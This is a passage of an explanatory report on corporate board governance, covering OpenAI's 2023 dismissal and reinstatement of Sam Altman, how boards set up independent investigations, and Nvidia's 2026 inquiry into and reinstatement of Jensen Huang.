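Hagey's explanation, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, is that the board failed to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go. Nadella also testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors, and called their conduct "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. A better explanation from the board might have swayed employees who knew nothing about the allegations, but it would have had less effect on Murati and Sutskever, who changed sides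 even though they had supplied or written down most of the evidence.

Robertson and colleagues reported that Murati testified OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". On Monday morning she urged Nadella to make a public statement of support so that researchers would not leave for "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk. When researchers expect others to leave, even those who would rather stay have a reason to leave early, because each departure makes the company less attractive.

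The directors' behaviour suggests how much Microsoft's offer mattered. The pressure on them began before the offer, since they were already discussing Altman's return on Saturday. But on Sunday they still felt able to refuse him and appoint Shear, and they gave way two days after Nadella's announcement. Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that Toner testified the offer "changed the calculus for us" and "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats".

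Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. He said he had wanted to stop the team from starting a new company or joining a competitor, and to help the board regain control of its employees. Tasha McCauley, another director, had the impression that he wanted the old leadership back, People Matters reported. Microsoft was a defendant in Musk's lawsuit, so Nadella had reason to play down its influence. Former directors had reason to blame outside pressure rather than their own mistakes.

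The directors seem to have reversed their decision because they believed the company would otherwise collapse, and Microsoft's offer made that belief much more reasonable. Loyalty and money help explain why so many employees threatened to resign.

### Whether directors could accept the company's destruction

At a meeting after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever's testimony, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, and he thought she had said it even more directly. Employees quoted the remark in their letter as evidence against the board.

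Toner had a serious argument that a charity's directors may sometimes serve its purpose best by closing it. OpenAI had accepted something similar in its 2018 charter, which promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Investors had also signed contracts that put the mission ahead of profit. And if directors will never risk the company's survival, employees and investors can overturn any decision by threatening to leave.

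OpenAI's collapse would not have stopped the work. Nadella, asked about the possibility that OpenAI might implode, testified that the technology "just doesn't disappear". The board had dismissed Altman because it could not oversee him, but he and most of the researchers would probably have continued at Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit could not have dismissed him or delayed a release. The nonprofit would have kept its models but lost most of the people who understood them.

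Sutskever took a middle position. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely 'No'". That seems right, at least once Microsoft had made its offer. Toner testified that the offer changed the directors' view of how best to pursue the mission, which suggests that they also came to judge the matter by its likely results.

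Even a director who holds Toner's view has little to gain by sharing it with executives whose help the board needs. Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". If the directors had explained what they were doing to keep the company together, their answer would have been harder to use against them.

### What to prepare before the vote

The board needs an interim leader who supports the decision and will say so. Toner testified that Murati was willing to serve only if the board could "legitimize" the dismissal, and complained that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow but "didn't realize that she was the wind". The directors should have found out before the vote that her support was conditional. They could have asked Murati whether she would defend the decision to staff, what would make her withdraw and whether she would try to bring Altman back.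 If she had answered honestly, they would probably have had to delay or find someone else, though no interim leader could have made Altman less popular. The resolution appointing an interim chief executive should also give only the board the power to rehire the previous one.

A succession plan should name someone who could take over immediately and a few candidates for the permanent job. Boards can prepare one every year without arousing suspicion of a planned dismissal, because any chief executive may fall ill. With such a plan, OpenAI's directors might not have had to approach four outsiders in one weekend, and employees might not have had three chief executives in three days. The plan would have helped less if every credible internal candidate wanted Altman back.

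Directors should call their main partners themselves, after the vote and shortly before the announcement. An earlier call gives a partner time to lobby for the chief executive and, if the partner is a listed company, may give its executives inside information. OpenAI announced its decision while American stock markets were open, and Microsoft's shares fell. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, thought that a director should have contacted him, and said afterwards that "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*). A director could have answered his questions and asked what Microsoft would do if staff began to leave. Even after such a call, Microsoft would have wanted to keep the researchers away from its competitors. A clause in the partnership contract against recruiting OpenAI's staff might have restrained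 it, but antitrust and Californian employment law limit such clauses, so a board would need legal advice on whether it could enforce one.

A board can give employees a reason to wait by offering retention terms, such as payments to people who stay for six months, and by telling staff what will happen to their equity. OpenAI's directors could also have asked Thrive whether it would still buy the shares, or delayed the vote until after the sale. Either might have kept some undecided employees from signing. But the board could hardly have matched an offer worth $25 billion, and delaying the vote would have left Altman in charge for longer. Payments would also have done little to keep people like Pachocki, who left before anyone had offered them anything.

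One director should speak for the board and be ready to meet staff every day. In 2023 Sutskever defended the decision to employees on Friday, but by Monday he had signed their letter opposing it. A well-prepared spokesperson might have avoided Toner's remark about the company's destruction and given Nadella a consistent answer. That person would still have needed facts to share, and the directors had not decided which they could disclose.

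Finally, the directors should agree in advance on what would change their minds. Proof that a central allegation was false should count, and so might losing so many key researchers that the company could no longer operate its models safely. Angry posts and a fall in a partner's share price should not. The directors should also decide what they would require before taking the chief executive back, such as an independent investigation. OpenAI's board seems to have had no such plan. Altman told Murati that the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", yet on Sunday they appointed Shear. If they had known their conditions on Saturday, they could have bargained before Microsoft's offer strengthened Altman's position, or held out with an understanding of the risks. They would have had to keep the conditions secret, because employees who knew how many resignations would reverse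 the decision could have set out to collect that many signatures.

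## Commissioning an independent investigation

Directors who disagree about a chief executive's conduct, or who want to reinstate one they dismissed, often agree to an outside inquiry first. They usually hire a law firm, which collects documents, interviews witnesses and reports its findings to a committee of directors. Any company can call such an inquiry independent, because no general rule of American law restricts the use of the word. Its independence depends mostly on terms the directors set before the interviews begin. OpenAI and Nvidia have disclosed only some of the terms of their inquiries.

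### Eight choices to make at the start

1. Who appoints the directors in charge. A chief executive who helps to choose them has influenced the inquiry before it begins, even if they turn out to be fair.
2. What ties those directors have to him. Friendship, joint investments, donations and long service together can matter as much as money. Directors who approved the conduct, or failed to notice it, also have their own reputations to protect.
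3. What other work the law firm does. A firm that earns fees from the company, or hopes to, has a reason not to upset its managers.
4. The scope. Written terms should list the questions and let the investigators add to them without asking management.
5. Access to evidence. Technicians working for the investigators should copy messages and files themselves, because managers who select documents can leave some out. A private law firm has no power to compel former employees to talk, so it has to persuade them.
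6. Protection for witnesses. The firm represents its client, not the employee in the room, and the client may later disclose what the employee said. Lawyers explain this at the start of an interview in what they call an Upjohn warning, after a 1981 US Supreme Court case. The board should add a written promise against retaliation, and someone other than the chief executive should decide witnesses' pay and promotion while the inquiry is open.
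7. The form of the findings. The firm can deliver a full written report, a set of slides or only a spoken briefing.
8. Who may publish them. If the directors wait until they have heard the findings, they can publish the ones that suit them.

The choice of directors to oversee the investigation affects all of it, because they hire the firm, set its questions and receive its findings. Boards rarely have ideal candidates. Long-serving directors may have to investigate their own oversight. New directors have no past decisions to defend, but their independence may depend on who chose them, and in a crisis their appointment often requires the chief executive's agreement.

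### How Delaware courts test a committee

Delaware's main cases on committee independence come from lawsuits that the committees were trying to end. A shareholder who thinks directors or officers have harmed the company can bring a derivative suit, which is a lawsuit on the company's behalf. The company may respond by forming a special litigation committee of directors who are not defendants. The committee investigates the claims and, if it thinks pursuing them would not benefit the company, asks the judge to dismiss the suit.

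The Delaware Supreme Court set the test in *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981). William Maldonado had sued ten officers and directors of the Zapata Corporation in 1975 over a change to share options that saved executives tax at the company's expense. Four years later, the board appointed two new directors and made them a committee with the final say on the company's position. The committee recommended dismissing the suit. The court held that a board could delegate the power to make this decision even if most of its members had conflicts. But it declined to apply the business judgment rule, because directors judging fellow directors might feel a "there but for the grace of God go I" empathy.

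A judge therefore examines such a committee in two steps:

1. The company must prove that the committee was independent, acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds for its conclusions after a reasonable investigation. The shareholder does not have to prove the opposite.
2. If the company succeeds, the judge may still apply his or her own business judgment and refuse to dismiss the suit.

In the Oracle case of 2003, a thorough committee failed the first step. Shareholders accused Larry Ellison, Oracle's chief executive, and three other directors of selling shares while they knew that results would disappoint. Oracle gave the investigation to a committee of two Stanford University professors, Hector Garcia-Molina and Joseph Grundfest, who had joined the board after the sales. Their lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses, and the committee's 1,110-page report recommended ending the suit.

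Leo Strine, then a judge on the Court of Chancery, refused. One of the accused directors, Michael Boskin, was also a Stanford professor and had taught Grundfest. Another, Donald Lucas, was a Stanford graduate and a major donor. Ellison had given the university millions of dollars and had discussed giving it far more. Garcia-Molina and Grundfest had tenure, so none of these people could easily have had them fired. But Strine reasoned that friendship, collegiality and loyalty to an institution also influence people, and that a professor might hesitate to accuse a colleague and two benefactors of insider trading.

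The professors had to prove their independence, and Strine held that their shared ties to Stanford left too much doubt, though he did not find that either was biased. Their report had also omitted many of the ties, which the shareholders' lawyers then uncovered. In 2004 Strine ruled for the accused directors without a trial, so the committee had probably been right about the merits. But the company spent another year in litigation because the committee's members had these ties and had not fully disclosed them.

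These tests apply to committees that ask a court to end a lawsuit, not to every internal review. OpenAI's directors did not need a judge's permission to accept WilmerHale's findings, and Nvidia's directors will not need it to accept Joon Kim's. In other settings, Delaware courts usually presume that directors are independent until a shareholder shows otherwise. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), about the media company run by Martha Stewart, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a director's friendship with her did not by itself overcome that presumption. The court acknowledged that the result can depend on who has to prove independence.

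The Oracle case is still a useful warning for a board choosing a committee, because employees and investors who doubt an inquiry will look for the same ties Strine did, without presuming anything in the directors' favour. Directors can ask each candidate for a written list of social, charitable and business links to the chief executive, and publish any they decide are acceptable.

### What WilmerHale examined and found

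OpenAI agreed on 21 November 2023 to take Sam Altman back, before its review began. On 8 December, a special committee of its new board hired WilmerHale to conduct the review. The committee's members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had both joined the board under that agreement. WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, their advisers and OpenAI's executives. It examined complaints made to the earlier board and further issues that it identified itself.

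Three months later, OpenAI published a summary of about 400 words with these findings:

- A breakdown in trust between the earlier board and Altman led to the events of 17 November.
- The board's public statement that day accurately described its decision and reasons.
- The directors believed that dismissing Altman would ease internal management problems, and did not expect it to destabilise the company.
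- Their decision did not come from worries about whether products were safe or secure, how fast OpenAI was developing them, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners.
- They acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.
- They acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss him.
- His conduct "did not mandate removal".

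After reading these findings, the committee told the full board to endorse Altman's return, which it did.

The Japan Times (2024) reported that Altman "was cleared of any wrongdoing that would have mandated being fired". That is close to the published finding, but "cleared" suggests a verdict on his honesty, which the summary does not give. OpenAI also did not disclose what further issues WilmerHale had identified or what it concluded about them.

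The finding about safety rules out several subjects as the source of the directors' concerns, including statements to investors and customers, but the directors' complaint was about what Altman had told the board. Helen Toner later alleged that he gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes, which could be true without contradicting any of the seven findings. On the day the summary appeared, she and Tasha McCauley wrote that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight" should be unacceptable. The summary does not show whether WilmerHale thought their description of Altman was fair.

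### The dispute over the missing report

In April 2026, The New Yorker reported that WilmerHale had not produced a written report, a point that Tech Brew highlighted in its account of the article. OpenAI said that WilmerHale "briefed" the committee several times, but OpenAI did not mention a document, which is consistent with The New Yorker's reporting. The Japan Times had attributed the findings to "a report", so most readers probably assumed that WilmerHale had written one.

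The New Yorker also reported that Altman had been consulted on the directors who would oversee the review. This is consistent with the negotiations of November 2023, when he discussed possible directors with Microsoft's executives before agreeing to return. His involvement does not prove that Taylor or Summers favoured him. The committee in Zapata also consisted of new directors chosen by a board that included defendants, and the court did not disqualify them for that reason. But the court did require proof of their independence, and nobody outside OpenAI has been able to demand the same proof for Taylor and Summers.

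Taylor and Summers defended the review in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that Toner and McCauley had both given it ample input, and that the committee had carefully considered this input. They also wrote that WilmerHale had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman, and that they themselves had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. Their experience with him is relevant to whether they should keep him, but it is weak evidence about his candour in 2023, because a chief executive who has just lost his job for a lack of candour has a strong reason to be forthcoming with the directors who replaced his critics.

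Lawyers who favour spoken reports argue that they are quicker, protect witnesses and leave no single document for opponents to demand. OpenAI had reason to worry about opponents. Elon Musk first sued the company on 29 February 2024, eight days before it announced the investigation's results, and The Wall Street Journal had just reported that the SEC was examining whether OpenAI had misled investors. The committee also had a specific decision to make about Altman's future, which two attentive directors could make after listening to their lawyers.

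That explains why OpenAI did not publish a report, but it does not fully justify the lack of a written one. WilmerHale could have written a confidential report for the directors alone. Three new members joined the board on the day OpenAI announced the findings, and others have joined since. They cannot check a briefing given to other people, and nobody can check the summary's fairness against a full text. If a similar complaint about Altman reached the board today, the directors would need to know which of the old allegations WilmerHale had tested and which it had found unsupported, and they would have to rely on colleagues' memories and whatever notes the lawyers kept.

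The decision may have harmed Altman too. If WilmerHale found out in the winter of 2023 how little of his memo Ilya Sutskever had checked, an account of that would have helped Altman more than the finding that his conduct did not mandate removal. The public learned about the lack of checking from Sutskever's deposition almost two years later.

### What the trial added, and what privilege covered

The depositions and 2026 trial in Musk's lawsuit made public much of the detail that OpenAI's summary had left out. Altman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Mira Murati answered questions under oath about the events that led to the dismissal.

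In the Upjohn case, the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege let a company keep its lawyers' interviews with employees confidential, but that its opponent could still ask the same employees what they knew. Musk's lawyers could therefore ask Murati what Altman had said to her, whether or not she had told WilmerHale. They could not normally demand to know what WilmerHale advised the committee to conclude from it. A related rule, the work-product doctrine, strongly protects notes that lawyers make because they expect a lawsuit.

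The testimony is a better source than the summary on particular episodes, because the witnesses testified under oath and opposing lawyers questioned them. It is worse in other ways, because the lawyers chose their questions to win a case about OpenAI's charitable purpose, the witnesses were recalling events from years before, and no neutral person recorded which accounts the documents supported. WilmerHale had 30,000 documents and witnesses with fresher memories, but OpenAI has never published the firm's assessment of any single allegation.

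### Nvidia's inquiry

Nvidia's board announced its investigation on 8 November 2026 and said that a committee of independent directors would oversee it. In the same statement, the board expressed confidence in Jensen Huang and his leadership team. The small outlet YAC News criticised this in *Nvidia board dismissed national security risks before investigating Jensen Huang* (2026), because the directors had vouched for him before they hired anyone to investigate. The criticism is reasonable because, although the board also promised to examine all available information, a witness who reads that the directors trust the chief executive may see little point in contradicting him.

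Two days later, the independent directors hired Joon Kim and his firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. Nvidia then had neither a chair nor a chief compliance officer (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang*). Harvey Jones became chair later that week. He also sits on the board committees that handle investigations, according to YAC News, but Nvidia has not confirmed whether he is on the one overseeing Kim. The Oracle test does not apply here, but under it a judge would closely examine Jones's 33 years on the board with Huang.

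It is also unclear who Kim's client is. The first announcement mentioned a committee, but in the second Nvidia wrote that "the independent members" of the board had retained him. If all of them are his client, all of them, including any who are close to Huang, can direct his work and hear his advice. If only the committee is his client, it can keep the inquiry separate from the rest of the board. An engagement letter should settle this, but Nvidia has not published one.

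In 2021 Kim and another lawyer, Anne Clark, investigated sexual harassment allegations against Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, who denied them. They interviewed 179 people and wrote a 165-page report. The state's attorney general published it, and Cuomo resigned a week later. Kim and Clark were working for the attorney general, an elected official who had promised the public an answer, whereas Kim's clients at Nvidia are directors, who have promised only "further updates as appropriate".

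The scope of the inquiry has grown considerably. It began with reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. On 4 December, Nvidia notified the SEC that its quarterly report would be late, and gave what Dina called the fullest account of the investigation so far. It now covers:

- whether Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore-based chip buyer, broke American law or Nvidia's policies
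- whether his relationships with Nvidia employees broke company policy
- the relationship between Ajay Puri, Nvidia's former head of worldwide field operations, and a former sales leader at Super Micro Computer, a server maker that buys Nvidia's chips
- possible breaches of export-control rules.

Nvidia is also re-examining some shipments of controlled products in Taiwan. Super Micro told Fortune that its former sales leader did not manage its overall relationship with Nvidia, its purchases of Nvidia's chips or their allocation to customers (Gerut, *Nvidia is probing ex-sales chief for relationship with Super Micro exec*, 2026). Huang told senators that he had not informed the board of his relationship with the Megaspeed executive (ABC News, *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report*, 2026).

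A wider scope suggests that the investigators are following the evidence, or that the first description was too narrow. It also makes Nvidia's own staff more important as witnesses. The company told the SEC that senior managers had failed to report their relationships as its policies required. It also disclosed that the outcomes of earlier reports about a former executive officer had not gone to the right people. Gerut identified him as Puri and the channel as Nvidia's internal "Speak Up Hotline". *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"* (Bomey, 2026) quotes Nvidia's admission that its policy did not specify when staff had to escalate such matters. Kim's team will need to ask who received the hotline reports and what they did with them. Anyone who handled those reports should not help run the inquiry or choose its documents.

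Nvidia has publicly admitted serious failures while its investigation is still open, because a listed company must tell investors when it finds a material weakness, a flaw in its controls that could let a significant error into its accounts. OpenAI never had to make comparable disclosures. Nvidia said the weaknesses had not caused any misstatement in past accounts, but it told investors to stop relying on management's earlier assurances about its controls and on the related opinion of its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers. Three days earlier, Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, had said she expected the quarterly report to be on time.

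As of 5 December, the inquiry had no announced end date, and the board had reinstated Huang before it finished. Nvidia's directors already face a lawsuit. If they later form a committee to end a derivative suit, the *Zapata* test will apply to that committee, and any member who helped to oversee Kim's work may have to defend it in court.

### A long report: Wells Fargo in 2017

Boards can publish a detailed account of a scandal while lawsuits continue. In September 2016 the bank Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million in penalties because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened perhaps as many as two million accounts without customers' permission. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over several years. John Stumpf, the chief executive and chair, retired that October. The independent directors set up a four-member committee and hired the law firm Shearman & Sterling,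 which held 100 interviews and searched 35 million documents.

Their 110-page report, published in April 2017, traced the problem to aggressive sales targets and to a structure that let the retail bank police itself. It named the executives responsible and explained what each had known and when. The directors wrote that Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the retail bank, had resisted outside scrutiny and that Stumpf had been too slow to see how serious the problem was. In May 2015 managers had told a board committee that the bank had dismissed 230 people over sales practices. The directors learned the true scale only from the settlement 16 months later.

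The board used the findings to justify taking back a further $75 million in pay from Stumpf and Tolstedt. Tolstedt had followed her lawyers' advice and declined to be interviewed, and the lawyers rejected the report as an attempt to blame her. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination by leaving dismissal figures and other information out of a 2015 memo.

The report was weakest on the directors. They had overseen Stumpf for years, and they criticised their own performance only mildly, mainly for not centralising risk control sooner. Shareholders were not fully persuaded, and two weeks after publication they re-elected the chair, Stephen Sanger, with only 56% of the vote. But they could read the directors' account of their own conduct and decide how much of it to believe, while OpenAI's employees and Nvidia's shareholders have much less to judge.

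### The three inquiries compared

The table applies the eight choices to each inquiry. "Unknown" marks a point without a clear public answer.

| Choice | OpenAI, 2023–24 | Nvidia, since November 2026 | Wells Fargo, 2016–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the directors in charge | The board formed under the deal for Altman's return. He was consulted on its members, according to The New Yorker | The board, which has not named them | The independent directors |
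| Their ties to the chief executive | Unknown | Unknown | They had overseen him as directors |
| The law firm's other work for the company | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Scope | The dismissal, complaints made to the earlier board and further issues that WilmerHale identified | Partly public, and wider since 4 December | Sales practices and their causes, including the board's role |
| Access | Dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents | Huang has promised to cooperate. Otherwise unknown | 100 interviews and 35 million documents searched. Tolstedt declined |
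| Protection for witnesses | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Form of the findings | Spoken briefings, according to The New Yorker | Unknown | A written report |
| Publication | A summary of about 400 words, released by the committee | No commitment beyond updates | 110 pages, released by the directors |

WilmerHale's review was probably the best placed in one respect, because Taylor and Summers had no earlier decisions about Altman to defend. Wells Fargo's directors were poorly placed to judge themselves, yet their inquiry is the easiest to assess because they published the evidence. Readers can correct for a known bias much more easily than for missing facts. The number of documents is a poor measure of quality in all of the cases, because lawyers can search millions of files by keyword and read only a small share.

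The gaps on witness protection are particularly serious at an AI company. OpenAI's employees gave evidence about a chief executive who had already returned and could influence their careers. When WilmerHale's review ended, OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy. These measures were useful for future complaints but came too late to protect the review's witnesses. Huang, too, is back in charge of people Kim may still need to interview.

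### Whether to publish

The usual argument against publication is that a company that releases its lawyers' conclusions may lose the legal privilege that lets it withhold the interviews behind them. Sharing this material with the government may also forfeit privilege, because the federal appeals court that covers California ruled in 2012 that a company cannot disclose privileged material to prosecutors and still withhold it from private opponents. Nvidia has more reason to worry about this than OpenAI did, because it has to deal with the SEC and export-control officials.

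Spoken findings may also have to be disclosed. In *SEC v. Herrera* (2017), a law firm had read its interview notes aloud to SEC lawyers without handing them over. A federal judge in Florida ruled that this was much the same as giving the SEC the notes, and ordered the firm to produce them to the defendants. Shareholders can sometimes obtain privileged papers too. In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld an order for Walmart to show a pension fund confidential documents about how the company had handled bribery allegations in Mexico. The fund had made a books-and-records demand, a shareholder's legal request to inspect corporate documents, and had shown good cause to see them.

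Witnesses may be more candid if they do not expect to read their words in the press. Investigators can leave out names, but this protects a bank's hundreds of branch managers better than the few executives who work closely with an AI company's chief executive. Colleagues would have recognised Murati's account at once, even without her name. But a witness who expects the board to suppress the findings has little reason to risk speaking. Before publication, lawyers can show witnesses any passage based on their evidence and agree with them on what to leave out.

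The litigation risk of publishing a report depends on what the public already knows. Wells Fargo had settled with regulators before its directors published their findings, so the findings gave the bank's opponents less new information than they would have if the facts had been secret. OpenAI faced a new lawsuit and a possible SEC case, and a detailed report might have given its opponents a list of witnesses and documents, but those opponents obtained depositions anyway. An AI developer in the same position should compare the harm from publishing a careful report now with the harm from having its executives contradict one another in court two years later.

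Some material should stay confidential whatever the investigation finds. Kim may come across classified intelligence, evidence that prosecutors want to keep secret, or private details with no bearing on Nvidia's policies. A report on a frontier developer might have to omit how someone got past a model's safeguards. Such material justifies redacting passages, but rarely withholding every finding about what a chief executive told the board.

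The best arrangement is probably two documents. The first is a factual report for publication, which sets out each allegation, the evidence, the reply and the investigators' conclusion. The second is confidential legal advice on what the board should do. Separating them makes it much easier to argue that the advice should stay confidential, though a court may not agree. The directors should commit to publishing the factual report, and set a deadline, before they know what it will contain.

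If the board decides that a full report is too risky, the law firm should write and sign the public summary. At OpenAI, the special committee released WilmerHale's findings in a text that ends by expressing the committee's confidence in Altman. A signed summary would put the firm's reputation behind the choice of what to include, and the firm could state whether it had answered every question it was asked.

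## Deciding whether to reinstate the chief executive

A board that reinstates a former chief executive is making a new appointment, even if he returns within days. The directors need a separate vote and a separate decision record, which has to state why the reasons for his departure in the earlier record no longer keep him out. The business judgment rule protects this decision as it does a dismissal.

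Directors can have quite different reasons for wanting someone back, and each needs its own evidence:

- They were wrong about him. This requires findings that contradict the original allegations, ideally from someone who took no part in the first decision.
- They were right, but they have fixed the problem. They have to show what would now prevent a repetition, and that it would work without his goodwill.
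- They were right, but the company is worse off without him. Resignations, lost customers or a failed search for a successor could show this. None of that makes his conduct more acceptable, so a board acting on this reason should set the strictest conditions.

OpenAI's directors agreed to Sam Altman's return mainly because they feared the company would otherwise collapse.

The record should include what has changed since the chief executive left, who outside the board asked for their return, which conditions apply and who will check each one. Nvidia's board had to explain a change within six days.

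### How Huang left Nvidia

Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang's fate hangs on Nvidia's board after overnight meeting*, reported that Nvidia's directors met late on 11 November to consider removing Huang, after The Wall Street Journal wrote that they were preparing to dismiss him. They accepted his resignation that day. President Donald Trump had urged Huang to stay, according to a New York Times report cited in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Accepted Huang's Resignation* (2026). Nvidia announced the resignation the next morning and began looking for a permanent successor inside and outside the company.

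Three weeks later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee under oath that he had left voluntarily, citing his relationship with a staff member, and that the board "did not ask me to leave". Raw Story's *Insiders sharply undercut MAGA-friendly CEO's blockbuster testimony* (2026) contrasts this with a report by the news site Semafor, whose sources said that at least one director had urged him to resign before the meeting. One source said Huang had been warned to prepare his resignation or face possible dismissal. Spokespeople for Nvidia and Huang did not immediately comment.

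Both accounts could be true, because one director's advice is not a request from the board. But if a chief executive resigns while his directors are meeting to discuss dismissing him, the resignation is voluntary only in a narrow sense. The board later had more to explain if it had pressed Huang to leave, because it was then reversing its own judgement and not just letting him change his mind.

The directors' reasons are also in dispute. Harvey Jones, the chair, said on 17 November that Huang had resigned after disclosing behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. The Korea Daily's *Jensen Huang* (2026) cites a Wired report in which unnamed sources said the board's main concern was that he had repeatedly been dishonest with the directors. Huang has admitted "serious mistakes" in his personal life, but that admission does not address the alleged dishonesty. If the sources are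 right, the board could not properly reinstate him until it had reason to believe what he told it.

### From refusal to reinstatement

Huang wrote on social media on 17 November that he would be honoured to return if the board thought it best for the company. Hours later, Jones opened Nvidia's earnings call by saying that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". He added that the board had hired the search firm Heidrick & Struggles to find a permanent chief executive, according to The Hitavada's *Hours after Huang offers to return* (2026).

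The Straits Times' *Nvidia chairman says board does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026) describes a split in the administration. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called for a wholesale clean-up at Nvidia on 15 November, but Trump said the next day that he "would certainly not mind" if Huang returned. Elon Musk wanted him back.

Current and former employees, investors and others in Silicon Valley signed the "Stand with Jensen" petition. It asked the board to reinstate Huang while the investigation continued, unless there was compelling evidence that the company was better off without him. The organisers complained that he had lost his job without "meaningful due process", and that nobody had shown them evidence that the former Megaspeed executive was a spy. This was a fair objection to the espionage allegation, which investigators had barely begun to examine, but a weaker defence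 against a code of conduct breach that Huang himself had disclosed.

Huang testified that he spoke twice with Trump and once with Vice President JD Vance between his resignation and his return. By his account, Vance offered to give the directors access to the administration, which was willing to assure them that Huang's return would pose no national security risk. Huang, who stood to gain most from the offer, therefore heard it before the directors did.

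On Sunday 22 November the directors met Huang for several hours. *Nvidia's Huang disclosed more affairs to board before reinstatement* (Han, 2026) cites reports that he disclosed further relationships and expressed remorse, and that the board found he had violated the code of conduct. AsiaOne's *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026) reported that all ten directors nevertheless voted to reinstate him. Nvidia announced his reinstatement on 23 November, effective immediately.

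### How investors reacted

Investors feared losing Huang. By the morning of 12 November, Nvidia had lost about $600 billion in market value, according to Stanciuc. Its shares fell a further 6.6% in premarket trading, and the research firm Bernstein cut its target price from $400 to $200. "Jensen is Nvidia, right?" Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon told CNBC, as quoted in Inquisitr's *Nvidia board considers removing CEO Jensen Huang, Financial Times reports* (2026). But Rasgon also thought Huang's alleged relationship with a direct report made it much harder for the board to keep him.

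Nvidia's shares rose 5.2% after the market closed on 17 November, the day Jones ruled out Huang's return. The company had just reported quarterly revenue of about $116 billion, double that of a year earlier, and earnings of $2.70 a share, when analysts had expected $2.48. The rise suggests that investors no longer expected Huang's absence to ruin the company quickly. It does not show that they were glad to see him go, because the results probably explain most of it.

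Nvidia's directors owe duties to the company and its stockholders, so a falling share price is a legitimate concern for them. But investors may be selling as much because they fear the scandal as because they fear losing the chief executive. Bringing him back can ease their fear of losing him while prolonging their fear of the scandal.

### Testing the board's grounds

Nvidia said the directors based their vote on their meetings with Huang, which had satisfied them that he was candid and able to lead, and on the US government's input on national security.

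The board could reasonably treat Huang's new disclosures as a sign that he had begun to tell the directors everything, but the disclosures also suggest that he held something back when he resigned.

The directors could have checked Huang's answers against documents. AsiaOne's *Ex-Nvidia CEO misled top lawyer on affair with Chinese businesswoman, sources say* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Huang had misled several executives, including Tim Teter, the general counsel, about his relationship with the former Megaspeed executive. Reuters cited two people and internal correspondence it had reviewed. Joon Kim, the outside lawyer investigating for the directors, could have searched for the same messages and interviewed Teter before the vote. Kim may have done so, but Nvidia mentioned only the meetings with Huang when it explained why the board believed him.

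The government's input deserves some weight, because intelligence officials may know things that the directors are not allowed to know. But an assurance from an agency that had studied the evidence would deserve much more weight than one from a politician who already wanted Huang back, and Nvidia did not identify the source. The directors also have a reason not to disappoint the administration, because the company needs government permission to sell some of its chips abroad.

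Even a well-founded assurance would cover only part of what the board had to decide. Huang could pose no intelligence risk and still have broken export-control rules or misled his directors. The board should ask what the assurance covers, which agency is responsible for it, and whether officials will tell the directors if their opinion changes. If the answers are classified, the board can at least record that it asked.

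The meetings and the government's input seem to be the board's main new evidence between 17 and 23 November. Its investigation was still open, and its search for a successor had hardly begun. The board may have had good reasons to reverse its decision, but it did not adequately explain them in two sentences of a press release.

### The new controls and who they report to

The board set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee on 17 November, the day it refused to take Huang back, so the committee was not originally a condition of his return. Nvidia named Suzanne Nora Johnson as its chair and Stephen Neal and John Dabiri as the other members. They are to meet at least quarterly, sometimes without management, and to hire outside experts. The committee oversees future compliance, while a separate committee is responsible for Kim's investigation.

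Nvidia's national security and trade compliance teams report directly to the new committee. They also reported to Colette Kress on day-to-day matters while she was interim chief executive. Unless the board changed this arrangement, Huang took over that role when he returned and now supervises staff who may be witnesses in the investigation.

The company also announced on 23 November that it was looking for its first chief compliance officer, who would report to the board's nominating and governance committee. By 4 December it had changed the plan so that this officer would report partly to Huang, according to The Straits Times.

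Many compliance officers report to both the chief executive and a board committee. Regular contact with the chief executive can help them learn about problems early and get other managers to cooperate. But reporting to both is a poor arrangement while the chief executive is under investigation. If Nvidia keeps this arrangement, the committee alone should appoint the officer, set their pay and decide whether to dismiss them.

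### What Huang told the Senate

Huang's testimony on 3 December helped outsiders judge whether the board's confidence in his candour was justified. He said he had not told the directors about his relationship with the former Megaspeed executive. Teter testified that he had not known about it either. Huang had also left it off his security clearance paperwork because, he said, lawyers had told him he did not need to report it. According to Raw Story, he did not make clear which lawyers.

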